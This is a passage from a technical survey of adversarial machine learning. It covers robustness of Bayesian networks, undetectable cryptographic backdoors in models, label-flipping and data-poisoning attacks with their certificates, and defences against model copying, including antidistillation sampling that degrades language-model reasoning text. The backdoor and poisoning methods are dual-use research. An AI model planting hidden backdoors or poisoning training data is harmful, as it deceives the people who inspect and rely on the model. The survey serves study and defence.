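| Stochastic gradient descent | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4% | 86.4% |

The most robust network is also the least accurate, and its 91.4% accuracy is low for MNIST. However, in a larger comparison of more than 1,000 Bayesian networks, among those trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, more accurate networks and wider networks both tended to be more robust to the one-step attack. With variational inference, more accurate networks tended to be less robust, as with ordinary training.

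These tests do not show whether the networks are robust or only hard to attack. PGD ran for just 15 steps from one starting point. Bortolussi and colleagues also used ZOO, an attack that needs only the model's outputs, and it was much less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the outputs, so a vanishing gradient hinders it too. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network would have been a more independent test. A small gradient does not by itself stop the one-step attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

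### Adversarial examples behind a secret key

Cryptography can be used to build models that have adversarial examples near every input, but no efficient search can find them. The main tool is a digital signature, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures to add a backdoor to any model.

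Suppose we add a fixed rule to the robust linear classifier with 10,000 equal weights. The rule reads a signature from the third decimal place of 512 input coordinates, takes the other coordinates as the message, and reverses the classifier's answer whenever the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so gradient descent learns the same weights as before. Someone with the signing key can change any input's label by moving the 512 coordinates by at most 0.001 each, for a total length of at most 0.023. An attacker who lacks the key and follows the gradient gets only the gradient of the linear model, whose boundary is 100 away. Any other efficient method of finding the short perturbation would amount to forging a signature, even if the attacker can read the rule.

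Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this model satisfies one version of the universal claim but not the other. Every input can be turned into an adversarial example by a tiny perturbation, but no efficient attacker without the key can find one. The model is artificial because someone has to build the rule into it, and anyone who inspects the model can see the rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for certain methods that train only the output weights on top of random features. The person who plants it uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data.

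This limits what certificates can do, because an efficient procedure that correctly certified the honest models would have to reject the backdoored ones, and so would tell the two apart. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies a new classifier built from the original. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work in which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues likewise aim to remove backdoors without detecting them.

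Computational hardness can also protect a model's users. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited computing power fail to find them. It also proves that any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers requires some computationally hard problem. The construction creates the gap by modifying a natural learning problem, so it doesn't show whether a natural task such as image classification could have one. Broken defences give little reason to expect this, since their adversarial examples were usually easy to find once someone adapted the attack.

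## Perturbing outputs: training labels and returned predictions

The attacks described so far change the input to a finished model, but people can also tamper with outputs. Someone who controls part of a training set, such as a user who marks junk mail as harmless, can change the labels a model learns from. A company that sells access to a model can change the predictions it returns, to spoil the training of anyone who uses them to build a copy. The copy is trained with those predictions as labels, so the effect in both cases depends on how a trained model changes with its labels. In the kernel regime with squared loss, the trained model's predictions depend linearly on the labels.

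### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

For an infinitely wide network that starts with zero output and trains on the squared loss, the closed-form solution is a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = a(x)·y = Σ_i a_i(x) y_i, with a(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)).

The weights a_i(x) depend on the inputs, the architecture and the training time, but not on the labels. Suppose an attacker may change each label by at most ε. The prediction moves furthest when every label changes by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the shift is then exactly

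ε Σ_i |a_i(x)|.

The gradient of the prediction with respect to the labels is a(x) whatever the labels are, so a single sign step is the best possible attack.

Take two training inputs and a fully trained network with

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], k(x, X) = (0.8, 0.6), y = (1, −1).

The weights k(x, X) K⁻¹ are 0.667 and 0.267, so the prediction is 0.667 − 0.267 = 0.4. Their absolute values add up to 0.933, so the attacker can change the prediction's sign once ε passes 0.4/0.933, or about 0.43. With ε = 0.43, the attacker lowers both labels, to 0.57 and −1.43, and the prediction falls just below zero.

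As with pixels, changes with random signs would mostly cancel, so the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of labels.

Early stopping limits the damage from random label noise, but it can make a prediction more sensitive to an attack. In the example, the network learns the pattern (1, −1) a third as fast as the pattern (1, 1). The true labels follow the slow pattern and the attack follows the fast one. At training time t = 2, the prediction has reached only 0.157, and an ε of 0.22 is enough to change its sign.

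An ordinary random start adds a term that can bring the prediction closer to zero, but this term does not involve the labels, so the largest possible shift stays the same.

In the infinite-width kernel case with squared loss and real-valued labels, an attacker can change the sign of the prediction at x if ε Σ|a_i(x)| exceeds |f(x)|, and cannot if it is smaller. This calculation gives the best attack and, when that attack fails, a certificate that the sign cannot be changed. Whether a prediction is fragile depends on the data.

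The argument fails when training changes the features, because the kernel then depends on the labels. An example is the model f(x) = v(w·x), where v, w and x are single numbers, v and w both start at 0.1, and the only training example is at x = 1. At training time 2, the output at x = 1 is 0.36 if the label is 1 and 1.87 if the label is 2, about five times as much. With a fixed kernel and zero initial output, doubling the label would double the output. The gradient with respect to the labels still exists, but it describes the effect of only very small label changes.

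### Certificates against flipped labels

In classification, an attacker usually has to replace one class label with another. With labels of ±1, flipping label i changes a kernel regression's prediction by 2|a_i(x)|. The best attack flips the labels that most strongly support the current prediction. In the example, flipping the first label alone changes the prediction from 0.4 to −0.93.

An earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020), applies randomised smoothing to training labels. Its smoothed classifier predicts the majority vote of the least-squares classifiers that would result from flipping each label at random with probability q. The paper bounds this vote analytically instead of sampling. By its formula, a 99% majority guarantees that a prediction withstands up to 19 adversarial label flips when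 q is 0.4, but none when q is 0.1, so a useful guarantee needs very noisy training labels. In telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificates for neural networks against label flips. They use the soft-margin loss, which is zero once an example's output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. An infinitely wide network trained on this loss is equivalent to a support vector machine with the NTK as its kernel, and predicts the sign of

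Σ_i α_i y_i k(x, x_i), with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C,

where C sets how strongly training penalises errors. The coefficients α_i change when the labels change, so the prediction is no longer linear in the labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues write the optimality conditions for α as constraints and replace each product of variables with exact linear inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly but sometimes very slowly. The prediction at x is robust if the minimum of this program is positive.

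The tests used graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, using its own features and those of its neighbours. The table covers the two largest topics in the Cora-ML citation dataset, with 20 labelled papers. It shows the average share of 50 test predictions that provably stay the same when the attacker chooses one set of label flips to change as many of those predictions as possible.

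| Architecture | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (graph convolutions with ReLU) | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| SGC (the same without ReLU) | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| APPNP (spreads predictions along links) | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% |
| GIN | 81.6% | 61.6% | 44.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| Fully connected network, no links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

Results varied by several percentage points between random seeds, so most differences among the graph networks are too small to rank them. The network that ignores the links is clearly weaker. On artificial random graphs, SGC stood out, with 82% of its predictions certified when the attacker could flip 15% of the labels, against 48% for GCN.

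An attacker who can choose new label flips for each test paper is much stronger than one who must use the same flips for all of them. When four flips could be chosen separately for each paper, Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify any prediction of any graph network on this dataset, but more than 40% of predictions survived any four flips shared by all the papers. The certified share levelled off at intermediate numbers of flips, which they could not explain. Perhaps a few flips can push every prediction towards one class, which leaves the papers already in that class unchanged, while changing predictions in both classes at once takes many more flips.

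These guarantees are exact only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the output differs from the support vector machine's by at most order (ln w)/√w with high probability. This bound is about 0.09 for 10,000 neurons if the constant is 1. The integer program also limits the method to a few hundred labelled examples.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) removed the second limit by choosing a small C in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. If C times the sum of absolute kernel values in every row of K is at most 1, no training output can exceed 1 in absolute value. Every α_i then equals C whatever the labels are, so the prediction is again the sign of a sum that is linear in the labels. With two classes, sorting the labels by their contribution gives the exact number of flips needed to change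 the prediction. For kernel regression, they use the weights a(x) with a ridge penalty added.

On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions remained certified at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, certified none beyond 500. However, the certified CIFAR-10 network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it is in effect a linear classifier. Its inputs are features from a network that had already trained on unlabelled images. Label flips cannot affect those features, so the certificate is valid, but it does not cover a deep network that learns its features from the labels.

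For finite networks that do learn features, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds all the parameters that training could reach when an attacker alters a limited number of examples, including their labels. The method applies to any model trained with a first-order optimizer, such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds become too loose to be useful within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

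### Changing training inputs through the same formula

*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) uses the closed-form solution to attack training data without changing the labels. The attacker is the data's owner, who publishes slightly altered images so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a useless model. The owner chooses the alterations to maximise the network's loss on separate, unaltered images.

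Altering the training inputs changes both k(x, X) and K. The prediction depends on K through its inverse and an exponential, so it is not linear in the changes, and no simple expression gives the worst case. Yuan and Wu use 10 steps of projected gradient ascent. The closed formula lets them compute each gradient directly, whereas an attack on an ordinary network would have to differentiate through the whole training run.

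They altered every training image, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, and trained finite networks on the results. Training on altered rather than clean images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 33.3% and a DenseNet-121's from 92.7% to 37.8%. On MNIST, a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 1.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

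The attack works best when the changes are computed for a short training time. Changes computed for infinite training left the same ResNet-18 with 81.5% accuracy, because real networks stop training long before the altered data would have their full effect. The changes also have to be computed for many images together. In a test with a different kernel, computing them one image at a time left ResNet-18 at 89.8% accuracy, while computing them jointly for 4,000 images lowered it to 39.7%.

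These experiments suggest that the kernel formula describes some of the behavior of ordinary networks, but Yuan and Wu do not prove that the attack transfers to them. The damage was much smaller when the attacker altered only part of the training set. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that adversarial training and image transformations weaken the attack, and that several newer attacks protect data better. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the NTK to certify graph networks' predictions against altered training features.

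### Misdirecting the gradients of a copy

Providers of image classifiers often return a probability for each class. A copier can collect many such answers and train a new network f(x; θ) on them with the cross-entropy loss. If the provider returns probabilities y for an image x, gradient descent moves the copier's parameters in the direction

Σ_i y_i ∇_θ log f_i(x; θ),

where f_i is the probability that the copy gives to class i. This direction is linear in y, even when the copy is a deep network that learns features, because it describes only one training step.

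Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, use this in a defence called gradient redirection. The provider picks a direction z in parameter space and returns altered probabilities ỹ that push the copy along z as far as possible:

maximise Σ_i ỹ_i v_i, with v_i = z·∇_θ log f_i(x; θ),

subject to ỹ being a valid set of probabilities and Σ_i |ỹ_i − y_i| ≤ ε. The number v_i measures how far class i pushes the copy along z. The best solution moves up to ε/2 of probability to the class with the largest v_i and takes it from the classes with the smallest.

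Suppose y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), v = (−1, 0.5, 2) and ε = 0.4. The provider moves 0.2 from the first class to the third and returns (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The first class is still the most likely, but the push along z changes from −0.4 to +0.2, so the copy moves in the opposite direction.

Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure is optimal for one query when the provider knows the copier's network and its current weights. In practice the provider knows neither, so the full defence computes the perturbations for a substitute network trained for ten epochs on the copier's queries. It also uses the same z for every query, so that the effects of the perturbations add up over training instead of cancelling.

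The table shows the copy's classification error when the copier's queries resemble the provider's data. The middle columns give results for a fixed drop in the provider's accuracy, and the last two for a fixed average total change in the returned probabilities, which can be at most 2.

| Dataset | No defence | Provider loses 1 point | Provider loses 5 points | Change of 0.1 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
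| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 43.4% | 53.0% | 36.5% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 40.3% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 41.8% | 55.6% |

On CIFAR-10, giving up one percentage point of accuracy nearly doubles the copy's error, although the copy still classifies more than 83% of images correctly. Changing the probabilities by 0.1 raises the copy's error by only half a percentage point, so the defence has a substantial effect only when honest users also receive visibly distorted probabilities.

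### Poisoned reasoning text

A language model returns text, and many models write out their reasoning before answering. Copiers value this reasoning as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the provider's model picks each token, the word or word fragment it writes next. They use a proxy model, with parameters θ_P, to stand in for the unknown copy, and a loss ℓ that measures the proxy's errors on a chosen task. The provider samples each token with probability proportional to

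exp( (1/τ) log p(token; θ_T) + λ Δ(token) ),

where θ_T are the parameters of the provider's model, τ is the usual sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The term Δ estimates how much the proxy's loss would rise if the proxy trained on that token. A small training step moves θ_P along ∇ log p(token; θ_P), so to first order the loss changes in proportion to

∇ℓ(θ_P) · ∇ log p(token; θ_P).

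Computing a separate gradient for every token would take far too long, but the same inner product is the rate at which log p(token) changes as θ_P moves along ∇ℓ. The provider can therefore store a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task, and compare the two copies' probabilities for all tokens at once. Tokens that get a higher probability from the worsened copy than from the original receive a bonus.

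Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. The provider's model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy was a Qwen model and the copy was a Llama model. Training on the provider's reasoning could make the copy worse even when the provider's model kept 70% accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature instead made the copy worse only after the provider's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

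The harm to users is greater than the loss of accuracy alone. In one published sample, from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the reasoning opens with unrelated repeated words, followed by a correct solution. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and repetitive loops, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports reasoning that switches language in reply to an English question. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the reasoning after the model produces it, which leaves the model's own answers unaffected.

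The protection may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that further training removed nearly all the damage the defenses did to a copy, at settings that cut the provider's own accuracy by a relative 10% or 30%.

### What a proof about copying could cover

None of these papers proves that a defence works against every copying model. Mazeika and colleagues' theorem covers one training step of a known network and does not bound the finished copy's accuracy. The derivation of antidistillation sampling covers one small step of the proxy, and the evidence that it transfers to other models is experimental.

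If a copier trains in the kernel regime, on the squared loss with a known kernel, the provider could calculate how much altering its answers can change the copy's predictions. The finished copy's prediction at x is a(x)·ỹ, where ỹ now lists the returned answers to all the queries. If each answer changes by at most ε, the most this can shift the prediction is ε Σ|a_i(x)|. A certificate against label poisoning at x therefore also proves that the provider's defence fails at that input.

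A provider can't keep a classifier accurate and also guarantee protection against every copier. A copier can discard the probabilities and keep only the most likely class. If that class is correct for 99% of queries, the copier has a training set with 1% wrong labels, which many learning methods tolerate. Mazeika and colleagues tested copiers who did this. At small budgets, these copiers usually did worse than those who used the full probabilities, because they had discarded useful information, but they lost less accuracy as the defence became more aggressive.
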